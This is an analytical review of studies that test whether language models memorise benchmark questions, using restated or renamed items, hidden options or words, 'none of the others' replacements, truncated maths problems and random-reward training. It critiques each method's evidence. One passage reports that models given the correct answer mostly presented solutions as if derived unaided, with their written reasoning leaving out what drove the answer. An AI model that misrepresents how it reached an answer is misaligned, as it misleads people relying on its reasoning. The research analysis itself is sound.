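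| Family relations | A direct relation becomes a long chain of relatives | 52% → 45% | 49% → 21% |
| Number series | Planet names or long codes stand for digits | 77% → 60% | 28% → 6% |
| Directions | The route gains detours that cancel out | 64% → 44% | 29% → 17% |

On average across the tasks, GPT-5 lost 27% of its original accuracy and GPT-4o lost 47%. Two human evaluators averaged up to 99% on the original and restated questions. Borah and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on surface patterns and lack genuine understanding.

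### Restated questions with different answers

The argument from failure doesn't apply to several of the examples that Borah and colleagues print, because restating the question changed its answer. In one family puzzle, V points at a boy and calls him the son of the only son of V's grandfather, which makes the boy V's brother. The restated version calls him the son of the only son of V's great-grandfather's only grandson. That grandson is V's father, and if V is male, the father's only son is V himself. The boy is then V's son, as GPT-5 answered. Borah and colleagues marked this wrong because they had kept "brother" as the correct answer.

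A logic problem has a similar fault. In the original, any game selling over a million copies enters a Top 10 list. The restated version makes such sales "a necessity" for a place on the list, which reverses the rule, because the sales are now required but no longer guarantee a place. GPT-5 pointed this out and concluded that a game with over a million sales was not necessarily in the Top 10. Borah and colleagues counted this answer as an error too. They had used a theorem prover to check that the formulas were equivalent, but a prover can't check whether an English sentence matches its formula.

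In a third example, two walkers set off in opposite directions in the original question, but the restated question leaves this out. GPT-5 assumed that they started in the same direction and gave a different answer. Only the fourth printed failure is clearly the model's own error. GPT-5 decoded a number series and correctly found the missing term, 31, but then answered with the term that would follow the end of the series.

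Four examples are too few to estimate how many of the 1,108 questions have such faults, but they cast doubt on GPT-5's fall from 98% to 56% on formal logic until someone rechecks the restated questions. However, two people had approved the questions with high agreement, and the near-perfect human scores are hard to explain if such faults are common.

The definitions in *MMLU-SR* have a milder form of the same problem. In one question, "Dummy" stands for Tay-Sachs disease and is defined as a rare genetic disorder that progressively destroys nerve cells. This definition also fits Huntington's disease, and ChatGPT-4 read it that way, then chose cystic fibrosis. The vague definition only partly explains the error, because ChatGPT-4 had ruled out cystic fibrosis when the diseases had their usual names. It could have reached "Dummy" by elimination if it had done so again.

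In the "moral scenarios" subject, *MMLU-SR* replaced simple labels in the options, such as "true" and "false", with new words. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 14.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It may have consistently misread the labels, or the altered items may contain a mistake. This subject accounts for 5.2 of the 11.6 points that GPT-4o lost in the humanities when the options changed.

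### The extra work of decoding

A changed question can be equivalent to the original and still take more steps to solve. In one of the direction problems, a walk of 5 km north and 3 km east becomes 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north. Suppose a solver handles each leg correctly 95% of the time, uses the same method for both routes and has memorised neither. It will get the two-leg route right in 90% of cases (0.95²) and the six-leg route in 74% (0.95⁶). The drop measures its reliability over longer calculations and isn't evidence that it depends on familiar wording.

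Renamed questions add a different kind of work, because a model has to connect each new word with its meaning before it can start on the problem. The effect may depend on whether the model can write out that work. GPT-4 rewrote one of the scrambled mathematics problems in normal spelling before solving it. In *MMLU-SR*, by contrast, Wang and colleagues told the GPT and Gemini models to answer with a letter, and scored Llama 3 by the probability it gave to each option. The models had to match as many as five new words with their definitions without writing anything down. Some of the drop in scores might disappear if they could first restate the question in ordinary terms.

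Cao and colleagues tested whether models could read scrambled text separately from whether they could answer questions about it, using the same news sentences for both. If a model can restore a question but not answer it, decoding alone is unlikely to explain the failure. Neither *MMLU-SR* nor *LogiQAte* includes a comparable measure for all its questions.

Khouja and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether respelling also makes puzzles harder for people. They recruited 172 monolingual English speakers with university degrees and gave each person one of six easy puzzles, in either the original or a new spelling. Scores averaged 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions. Few of these people can have known Kabyle or Warlpiri, so prior knowledge of the languages is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Two puzzles did contain words resembling English ones, such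 as *pásta*, which may have helped a little with the originals. People with respelled puzzles also tended to give up sooner, though that difference could be chance.

The estimated human drop is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to 12 points. Khouja and colleagues also report two different results for the models on the same six puzzles. In an appendix, the models' score falls from 27.8% to 15.0%, more than twice the human drop. In the main text, it falls from 45% to 37%, and reasoning models lose only 5.8 points, about as much as people. The benchmark may therefore reveal a weakness specific to language models, or mostly a difficulty that people share. Testing more people on more of the puzzles would help to show which.

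The human result for *LogiQAte* suggests the opposite, since its two evaluators made almost no mistakes. But people with enough time can follow a long route on paper, and the results of two careful students are little evidence of how most people would do.

### Longer prompts and unfamiliar tokens

Definitions make questions much longer. The enzyme question, including its options, grows from 18 words to about 125 when all five terms are renamed, and some of the drop in accuracy could come from this extra text. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by adding the same definitions but keeping "enzyme assay" and the disease names. Any drop in accuracy on that version would come from the length or wording of the definitions, and any further drop after the names changed would come from renaming.

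Some of the *LogiQAte* questions are longer because they include details that don't affect the logic. The restated puzzle about the two walkers adds a barking dog, a vendor selling sugarcane and a woman knitting by the roadside. A lower score on this version could reflect distraction, which is a different weakness from memorisation.

*LingOly-TOO* largely avoids the problem of length because it swaps letters without changing the number of words. The new spellings may still split into more tokens, or less useful ones. Khouja and colleagues checked this with Aya 23, a multilingual model, by putting dashes between letters or feeding it the text one character at a time.

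| Spelling | Standard tokens | Dashes between letters | One character at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Respelled | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |

Splitting the words didn't improve accuracy, which Khouja and colleagues take as evidence that tokenisation alone doesn't cause the drop. But the gap between the original and respelled puzzles shrank from 3.7 points to 0.6 with dashes and 1.8 with single characters, which is consistent with familiar tokens explaining part of the original advantage. The scores are too low to confirm this, and Aya 23 had little training in reading words one letter at a time. The model may also need familiar tokens to use its knowledge of a language, so this experiment cannot fully separate the effect of tokenisation from the effect of that knowledge.

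### Memorised questions and useful knowledge

Borah and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B directly for memorisation, with a method that uses token probabilities to estimate whether a model saw a text in training. A score of 50% is no better than chance. The original logic problems scored 49% to 53%, and the restated ones 56% to 59%. For family puzzles, the score rose from at most 60% to as much as 82%. Borah and colleagues interpret the increase as greater reliance on memorised patterns.

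The result is better evidence against the method than for memorisation. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and is very unlikely to have been trained on the restated questions, so a test for training data should have given them lower scores than the originals. Their unusual wording probably affected the scores. The near-chance scores for the original logic problems also give no sign that the model had memorised them.

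As a control, Khouja and colleagues tested models on five puzzles from the 2025 Olympiad, which came after the models' training cutoffs and were not yet online. GPT-4o scored 16% on the originals and 9% on the respelled versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 25% to 15%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 25% to 20%. The sample is small, but memory of the puzzles can't explain these drops because the models could not have memorised them.

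Knowledge of the languages is a more likely cause. When Khouja and colleagues removed the examples needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 8% of the answers right in the original spelling and 2% in the new spellings. It could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples because it already knew Welsh. Correct answers are evidence of prior knowledge here, since anyone who didn't know the language would have needed the examples. Respelling also lowered scores most on puzzles in widely spoken languages, including Japanese, Finnish and Italian, where the average drop was more than 50 points. Among the harder puzzles, the drop generally grew with the number of speakers.

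Whether a lower score on altered questions counts against a model depends on what the benchmark should measure. Linguistics olympiad puzzles test whether someone can infer a language's rules from examples, and a solver who already speaks the language can skip that step. Respelling the puzzles is a sensible way to correct for this, although it also makes them harder for people. Many MMLU questions, however, test knowledge of particular terms. Someone who knows that a missing enzyme causes Tay-Sachs disease probably learned it under that name, and would find it harder to recall from a definition that mentions only damaged nerve cells. A model may therefore score lower on the renamed question because the new wording makes it harder to recall knowledge that MMLU was designed to test.

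## Questions with an option, a word or a supplied answer hidden

A model can fail a renamed or scrambled question just because the question is harder to read, so a lower score is weak evidence of memorisation. *Test-set slot guessing* tests for memorisation more directly by hiding part of a question and asking the model to restore it, on the assumption that only a model that had seen the question could do so.

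Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced two masking tests in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*. In one, the model sees a multiple-choice question with one wrong option hidden and has to write the missing option. In the other, it has to supply a key word missing from the question.

Some wrong options are easy to infer from the others, so Deng and colleagues removed questions with options such as "yes" and "no" or mathematical symbols. They also removed any question in which two options were worded too similarly. The table shows how often four models restored the missing option word for word.

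| Benchmark | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52% | 57% | 0% | 1% |
| TruthfulQA | 12% | 10% | 2% | 15% |
| WinoGrande | 9% | 12% | 1% | 3% |
| OpenbookQA | 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| PIQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given the filters, guessing is unlikely to explain all of the 52% and 57% scores, so they are fairly good evidence that the two OpenAI models had seen MMLU questions. The low scores elsewhere are harder to interpret. HellaSwag's options are long continuations, and a model might fail to reproduce them exactly even if it had seen them. Llama 2 and Mistral are also much smaller than GPT-4, and smaller models are worse at both guessing and remembering.

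The evidence from hidden words is weaker. One question was "Where did fortune cookies originate?", with "fortune" hidden. Someone who had never seen the question could easily guess "fortune". Deng and colleagues point out that "sweet", "yellow" or "chocolate chip" would also fit the gap, but few people ask where yellow cookies originated.

On TruthfulQA, four commercial models restored 16% to 23% of the hidden words, and 25% to 42% when they also received the web address of the question's source. The address may have contained the hidden word, since web addresses often include the subject of the page.

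### A control with new questions

How easily a missing option can be guessed depends on the other options. The pencil question offers 5, 8, 11 and 14 dollars. If the last is missing, a reader can fill in 14 because the amounts rise by three. Balepur and colleagues found that models could sometimes work out a whole missing question from its options, so restoring one option from the question and the other options should often be easier.

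Researchers can measure how much guessing contributes by using a post-cutoff control, a set of comparable questions newer than the model's training data. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* by generating new machine learning and finance questions from textbooks. They ran slot guessing with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using only questions whose options were short phrases, numbers or formulas.

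All three models restored some options in the new questions, which Islam and colleagues attribute to patterns in the options. The models restored far more in three older benchmarks. This difference is better evidence of contamination than a high rate on the older benchmarks alone, although the older options may also follow more obvious patterns.

The control has an unusual flaw, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, and a model may be good at guessing wrong options that it would have written. This would raise the scores on the new questions, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

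A low restoration rate doesn't show that a benchmark is free of contamination, because a model may have seen a question and its answer many times without being able to reproduce one of the wrong options. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) still uses slot guessing as one of three methods for finding models that have not seen a given benchmark.

### Slot guessing on 513 MMLU questions

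Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans*, tried both kinds of slot guessing on six models, with nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. For the hidden option, they told the model which answer was correct and counted a partial match if at least half of the tokens in its reply also appeared in the original. For the hidden word, they removed the longest content word of five or more letters and required an exact match. They flagged a question as contaminated if the model passed either test.

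| Model | Flagged by either test | Word restored | Option restored at least partly | Option restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.6% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.7% | 57.8% | 42.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 62.1% | 37.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.6% | 54.3% | 37.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1% | 50.0% | 37.6% | 15.0% |

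The average flag rate was 72.5%, and Reddy M and Karmakar conclude from this that the models had memorised the vast majority of the questions. They compare the word scores with a chance level of about 0.002%, the probability of drawing the right word at random from a vocabulary of 50,000.

Readers can often fill a gap in a question from the context and what they already know. For example, anyone who remembers school biology will complete the invented question "Which gas do plants absorb from the air during ____?" with "photosynthesis". Language models learn by predicting words from their context, so they should be very good at this, whether or not they have seen the question.

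Choosing the longest word probably makes the problem worse, because long words are often technical terms with few plausible substitutes. An arbitrary detail, such as the name "Maya" in the pencil question, would be a better choice. The question could have been about anyone, so a model that restored "Maya" would probably have seen the question before. The longest-word rule would never hide the name, because the question contains longer words.

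The estimate of memorisation depends heavily on the baseline. If a model that had never seen the questions could restore half of the hidden words from context, the same correction for guessing would give (62.1 − 50) / (100 − 50), suggesting that GPT-4o had memorised about 24% of the questions. With a baseline of 0.002%, the estimate is still 62.1%. The true baseline is unknown, but researchers could estimate it by hiding words in new questions of the same kind.

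The rule for partial matches is also loose. If the missing option is "14 dollars" and the model writes "8 dollars", the amount is wrong, but half of the words match, which is enough for a partial match if each word counts as one token. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that chance would produce partial matches about 5% of the time. They don't mention filtering out options with similar wording, so the real figure could be much higher.

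If both tests detected memorised questions, they should mostly flag the same ones. The figures in the table imply that GPT-4o passed both tests on about 27% of the questions, compared with the 23% expected if the two results were unrelated. The differences are similarly small for the other models except DeepSeek-R1. These results don't rule out memorisation, since a model might remember a question's wording but not its wrong options. But they fit poorly with a claim that models have memorised most of the questions.

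Reddy M and Karmakar find support in a separate web search, which flagged 13.8% of the questions because much of their wording and the correct answer appeared in the results. Science and technology subjects had the highest rate under both methods. But those subjects tend to have numerical options and fixed technical vocabulary, which make missing pieces easier to guess. It would be more informative to check whether models restored more of the missing pieces in the questions that the search flagged.

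DeepSeek-R1's results probably reflect a fault in the procedure. The model never restored a word exactly, even though some must have been obvious, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches. Reddy M and Karmakar call this "distributed memorization", meaning the model stored the ideas but not the wording. But in another of their experiments, it scored only 29% on ordinary MMLU questions, barely above chance. A program that treated the model's long written reasoning as its final answer could produce all these results, since that text would contain many of the right words but never match exactly.

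### The correct option replaced by "none of the others"

Hiding the correct option tests something else, because the model has to choose an answer without it. Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" and reported that accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on a private university-entrance exam. These are relative losses, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%.

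| Exam, in its original language | Average accuracy, original | Average accuracy, altered | Absolute loss | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 66% | 30% | 36 points | 57% |
| Private exam (Spanish) | 69% | 38% | 31 points | 50% |

Relative losses can make a weak model look robust. Llama 2 7B had the third-smallest relative loss on the English MMLU questions, 27.5%, but only because its score started at 40% and fell to 29%, close to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 53% of its original score and still finished higher, at 40%.

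The private exam is more useful for judging memorisation because its questions had never been public. The models are very unlikely to have memorised them, yet accuracy still fell by 31 points. Memorised test items might explain at most the extra five points lost on MMLU.

Even those five points have other possible causes. The exams cover different subjects, and some questions in the private exam seem to have had three options instead of four, which leaves fewer to reject. Average losses were also slightly larger in translation than in the original language for both exams, 58.4% against 56.9% on MMLU and 50.2% against 49.8% on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues had expected the opposite, because contamination is more likely in an exam's original language.

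They also use "memorisation" more broadly, for any link between a question and its answer that a model learned in training. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, a January 2026 note by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, describes the replacement as breaking such surface-level associations. The replacement does break them, but some, such as the link between France and Paris, are ordinary knowledge that an exam should reward.

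### The medical version

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the same replacement to 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was now correct. They asked six models to reason step by step before answering both versions.

| Model | Correct on the original, out of 68 | Correct on the altered version | Drop |
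|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 42 | 26.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 40 | 33.8 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 | 33 | 36.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 points |

The paper calls these drops "relative", but they are percentage points. Its text and table also number the middle three models differently. The names above follow the text, which agrees with the figure of 18 for ChatGPT in Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*. That news report mistakenly gives the drops as total numbers of wrong answers. For example, DeepSeek-R1 got 11 altered questions wrong, not six.

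Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is unchanged, so they interpret the drops as a sign of pattern matching. All six drops were statistically significant by their test, but the sample is small, and the printed margins of error seem to come from a different set of questions. The endpoints of those margins are all multiples of 1/74, though the models were tested on 68 questions.

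### Whether rejecting every option is harder

Nearly a third of the 100 questions were left out of the test after the clinician's check, which suggests that the replacement often changes more than the wording. Medical questions often ask for the best next step or the most likely diagnosis, and removing the best option doesn't make the second best wrong. Sánchez Salido and colleagues' filter removed only about 5% of the private exam's questions, so some of the remaining questions, and some MMLU questions, may have had another defensible answer.

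Even on a valid question, choosing "none of the others" can take more knowledge than choosing the right option in the original version. A solver who recognises the right option doesn't need to know much about the others. When that option has been replaced, the solver may have to be sure that the remaining three are all wrong. A solver who judges each option separately and correctly rejects each wrong one 90% of the time will reject all three 73% of the time (0.9³).

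Replacing the correct option with "none of the others" adds more difficulty to some questions than to others. In the pencil question, a solver can work out 8 dollars, see that it is missing and choose "none of the others" with hardly any extra work. A question about the best treatment may be impossible to answer without comparing the options. This may partly explain why models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost less accuracy than the other models, since they can work out an answer before looking for it in the list.

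A habit of avoiding "none of the others" can greatly affect a model's score here, because that option is the right answer to every altered question. Always choosing it would score 100%, and never choosing it 0%. *WiCkeD*, by Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, reduced this problem by replacing a randomly chosen option with "None of the above", which is then correct only some of the time. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.1 points across 18 open models. To separate habit from knowledge, researchers could also report how often a model chooses "none" when the correct option is still there.

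People may also do worse when the correct answer is "none of the above". In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues found that the performance of 28 LLMs dropped by 30% to 50% on such questions, and they describe parallels with human performance. Neither Bedi and colleagues nor Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested people on their altered questions, so it is unclear how much of the drop they found is specific to language models. Sánchez Salido and colleagues recommend comparing models with people in future work.

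### The supplied answer hidden

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven*, tested whether models depend more on final answers or on the reasoning that leads to them. They gave models the correct answer along with the problem, then hid the answer. They used 158 Chinese puzzles that other researchers had altered slightly so that a familiar solution would often be wrong.

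The researchers tested ten models, but the reasoning was visible for only five. They collected the reasoning that each of these five wrote when it had the answer, and gave it back in different forms. Each accuracy figure in the table is an average over the same five models.

| What the model received with the problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89.5% |
| Reasoning that contained the answer | 77.0% |
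| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.9% |
| The same reasoning without any sentence that revealed the answer | 46.5% |
| Nothing | 28.6% |

Wu and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 84.75% to 57.85% when the answer was masked. However, the first figure averages all ten models and the second only five, and the models received reasoning only in the second condition. A better measure of the effect of masking is the 19-point fall in accuracy between the unmasked and masked versions of the reasoning.

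They conclude that the models' memory is anchored to answers and that much of their reasoning may be a justification made up afterwards. But accuracy should fall when the supplied answer is removed, whether or not they are right. Suppose a solver can solve a share p of the problems alone and adopts the supplied answer on a share a of the rest. Its accuracy is p + (1 − p)a with the answer and p without it, so accuracy falls unless the solver could already solve every problem or always ignored the supplied answer.

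The five models solved 28.6% of the puzzles without a supplied answer. If they adopted the supplied answer on 85% of the rest, they would score about 89%, close to the actual result. This calculation is the same whether they solved the first 28.6% by reasoning, from memory or with surface cues, so the higher score shows only that the supplied answer was useful.

The experiment also does not test what the models remember from training, because the prompt contained the answer. Wu and colleagues chose the puzzles partly because the models were unlikely to have seen them.

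The masked reasoning could be a fairer test if it still contained everything needed to work out the answer. For example, a model given "4 × 3 = 12, and 20 − 12 = [blank]" should be able to finish the calculation. But the models wrote this reasoning with the answer already available, so some of it may have relied on the answer instead of deriving it. Masking every mention of the answer could then make the problem impossible to solve from what remained. The models still scored twice as high with the masked reasoning as with no reasoning, so they were clearly using more than the final answer.

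Wu and colleagues also gave the models an answer and reasoning that disagreed with each other. Accuracy was 56.6% with the right answer and wrong reasoning, 41.4% with the wrong answer and right reasoning, and 8.1% when both were wrong. This is better evidence that a stated answer influences the models more than the reasoning beside it. Right reasoning still helped, since 41.4% is well above the 28.6% that the models scored on their own.

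When the models received the correct answer, they explicitly referred to it in only about 20% of their replies, ranging from 7% for QwQ-32B to 40% for a version of Grok 3 Mini. Many of the other replies presented a solution as if the model had worked it out unaided. A model's written reasoning can therefore leave out the information that most affected its answer.

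## Mathematics problems cut short

A single hidden word or option is often easy to guess from the text around it. Cutting off the end of a question makes guessing harder, because the model has to supply many words in the right order. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tried this with mathematics problems. They gave models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem, called the prefix, and let them continue the text however they liked. They then measured two things:

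- *partial-prompt completion*, or how closely the continuation matches the missing text
- *partial-prompt answer accuracy*, the share of shortened problems for which the continuation contains the correct final answer

### Restoring a problem and answering it

The pencil question has 25 words without its options. A 60% prefix ends at "Maya buys 4 pencils and pays", leaving out the ten words "with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get?" Suppose a model writes "with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she receive?"

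Wu and colleagues scored completions in two ways. *Exact match* counts only continuations that reproduce the missing text word for word, so this one fails. *ROUGE-L* gives partial credit based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Here that series has eight words, all except the amount and the last word. ROUGE-L divides the length of the series by the length of each text and combines the two results. Both texts have ten words, so the score is 0.8, even though the one fact that determines the answer is wrong.

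The model would also get the wrong answer, 38 dollars. But 20 dollars is a natural amount to hand over for a 12-dollar purchase, so another model might guess it and correctly answer 8 without having been trained on the question.

Other problems are much harder to guess. One comes from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that has long been public. It asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The 40% prefix was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, restored the rest word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. (The number is a perfect nth power whenever n divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1.) Llama3.1-8B, an open model of similar size from Meta, continued the same opening as a different question about divisors, added five answer options and chose 16.

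Nothing in the prefix suggests 2²⁴, so Qwen had almost certainly memorised the question. It may not have memorised the answer, since it could have completed the question from memory and then solved it.

The averages also leave it unclear whether the model remembered answers or solved the problems it had restored. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, restored 54.6% of the problems exactly and answered 53.6% correctly. Given the full problems, it solved 72.2%. If it solved the exactly restored problems at the same rate, they would account for about 39 of the 53.6 points. The other 14 or so might come from remembered answers, from problems it restored almost exactly, or from memorised problems being easier for it. Comparing the results problem by problem could help separate these explanations.

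### Newer problems and another model

Wu and colleagues ran the test on six sets of problems. AMC and AIME are American school competitions. LiveMathBench is a collection of problems whose May 2025 version came out after Qwen2.5. The table shows the share of problems restored exactly.

| Problem set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% prefix | 60% prefix | 40% prefix | Llama3.1-8B, 80% prefix | 60% prefix |
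|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 55.4% | 42.2% | 36.1% | 4.8% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

Qwen's 54.6% on MATH-500 would mean little without the other results. Llama scored only 3.8% on MATH-500, so the problems are unlikely to be so predictable that any model could restore them. Qwen is also unlikely to be unusually good at predicting mathematics problems in general, since it scored 0% on LiveMathBench.

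The argument needs both comparisons. The LiveMathBench result alone could mean that its problems are harder to predict than those in MATH-500, and the Llama result alone could mean that Llama is worse at mathematical text. Together they suggest that Qwen is better at predicting these older problems in particular, and contamination is the obvious explanation.

Training data can be contaminated by problems that closely resemble the test problems, even if it doesn't contain the test problems themselves. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of Reasoning* that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math confirmed training it on the separate training problems of MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the developers also acknowledged possible contamination because MATH's training and test problems are so similar. A near-copy in the training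 data could let a model restore a test problem exactly, and would also make the model's score on that problem less meaningful.

The answer scores are weaker evidence than the completions. Given the first 60% of each LiveMathBench problem, Qwen answered 2% correctly. It answered only 7% correctly when given the full problems, so its score on the shortened ones could not have been much higher, whether or not it had memorised any of them. The base version of Llama answered 2.4% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly, but only 1.6% of the full ones.

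AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 make a fairer comparison because they come from the same competition and Qwen did about equally well on the full problems, solving 4 of 30 from 2024 and 5 of 30 from 2025. Given only the first 60% of each problem, it still answered 4 correctly from 2024 but none from 2025. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with the completion results.

### The chat template

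The comparison also depends on how researchers present the shortened problem. A *chat template* is a set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, trained to continue text rather than hold conversations. "Instruct" versions have had further training on conversations. Without the template, the base model treats a shortened problem as text to continue, whereas the template makes the same words look like a message that needs a reply.

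| Model and format | Full MATH-500 problems | 60% prefix | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no template | 72.2% | 53.6% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with template | 50.6% | 20.2% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, no template | 83.6% | 31.8% | 38% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, no template | 43.6% | 15.0% | 34% |

The template lowered Qwen's accuracy on the shortened problems from 53.6% to 20.2%, although the model's training data was the same. Researchers who tested the model only with the template would have found much weaker signs of memorisation.

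Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison than the base version of Llama because it can solve many of the full problems. It still answered 15% of the shortened ones correctly, probably in part because some prefixes contain enough to work out the answer. A model will also sometimes guess the right number. The Instruct version of Qwen kept 38% of its accuracy, only slightly more than Llama's 34%. The clear difference in answer accuracy therefore comes from the base version of Qwen without the template.

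### Training with random rewards

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain why Qwen2.5-Math improved on MATH-500 even when it was trained with random rewards, while Llama gained little or nothing. Other researchers had found this surprising result in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a program normally checks the model's final answers and rewards the correct ones, which makes the model more likely to produce similar responses.

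Wu and colleagues reproduced this result, then trained Qwen on new arithmetic problems generated by a program from random numbers and operations. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made it collapse. They concluded that random rewards had mainly helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers to MATH-500. They also found that much of the apparent gain came from Qwen adapting to the chat template, since training brought its accuracy back towards the level it had already reached without the template.

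Their explanation of why random rewards have an effect involves a limit in the training algorithm. In their example, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach that limit at 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never applies and likely tokens tend to become even more likely. Memorised answers consist of likely tokens, but so do the steps of a method that a model knows well, so this mechanism would strengthen both.

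Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, also favour memorisation as the explanation. They gave shortened problems to other models and found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, but no sign of memorisation in Llama3.1-8B or OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. However, when they examined Qwen2.5-Math's internal workings, they assumed that every question it got wrong before the training and right afterwards had leaked, which is part of what they wanted to show. MinervaMath was also one of the two sets on which accuracy changed most, although Wu and colleagues' test found almost no exact recall there. Either the test missed some memorisation or the gain had another cause. Random rewards do not help in every setting. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty rewards and find that random errors mostly slow learning. In one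 of those studies, on code generation, there was no learning when the rewards carried no information about which programs were correct.

### The length of the missing text

Missing words are easier to guess when there are fewer of them. The first 80% of the pencil question ends "pays with a 20-dollar note. How", and almost anyone could guess the remaining words, "much change does she get?"

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often such guesses look like memorisation. He tested seven open models on MATH-500 and flagged a problem as memorised if the model's continuation had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75. The table shows the share of problems flagged when models were given the first 60% of the problem. DeepSeek made the two R1-Distill models by further training Qwen2.5-Math models, and Olmo 3 is a successor to OLMo-2.

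| Model | 8 words or fewer missing | 25 words or more missing | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5% | 5.5% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2% | 3.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17.4% | 0% | 9.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8% | 0% | 8.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.6% | 0% | 5.8% |

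In MATH-500, a 60% prefix leaves eight or fewer words missing in 36% of the problems, and an 80% prefix does so in 73%. These short endings accounted for between half and three-quarters of all flags at the 60% prefix, depending on the model. MinervaMath's endings are typically twice as long, which may partly explain why models restored so few of its problems.

The fall from 31.5% to 5.5% does not by itself prove that the flags on short endings were false. Longer passages are also harder to recite from memory, and the 5.5% represents only three of the 55 problems with 25 or more words missing.

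Problems that the models could not have memorised give better evidence. Anand used the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and the 30 of AIME 2026 as controls. All seven models predate AIME 2026, but three may have been trained on AIME 2025, and similar versions of some of its problems were online before the contest. He therefore also reported the AIME 2026 results separately.

Exact match flagged none of the controls with 40% and 60% prefixes, but with an 80% prefix it flagged 8.6% across the seven models and 6.2% on AIME 2026 alone. The flags on AIME 2026, at least, are false positives. Many AIME problems express the answer as a fraction m/n and end with "Find m+n", so an 80% prefix can leave only that request for the model to complete. ROUGE-L was less reliable, flagging 2.1% of the controls with a 60% prefix and 13.1% with an 80% prefix.

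The same problem appears in Wu and colleagues' results. Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama restored the rest for 17.8% of MATH-500 but also for 10% of AIME 2025, so much of the MATH-500 figure may be guesswork. Their main result is more reliable because it used exact match and a 60% prefix, for which Anand found no false positives.

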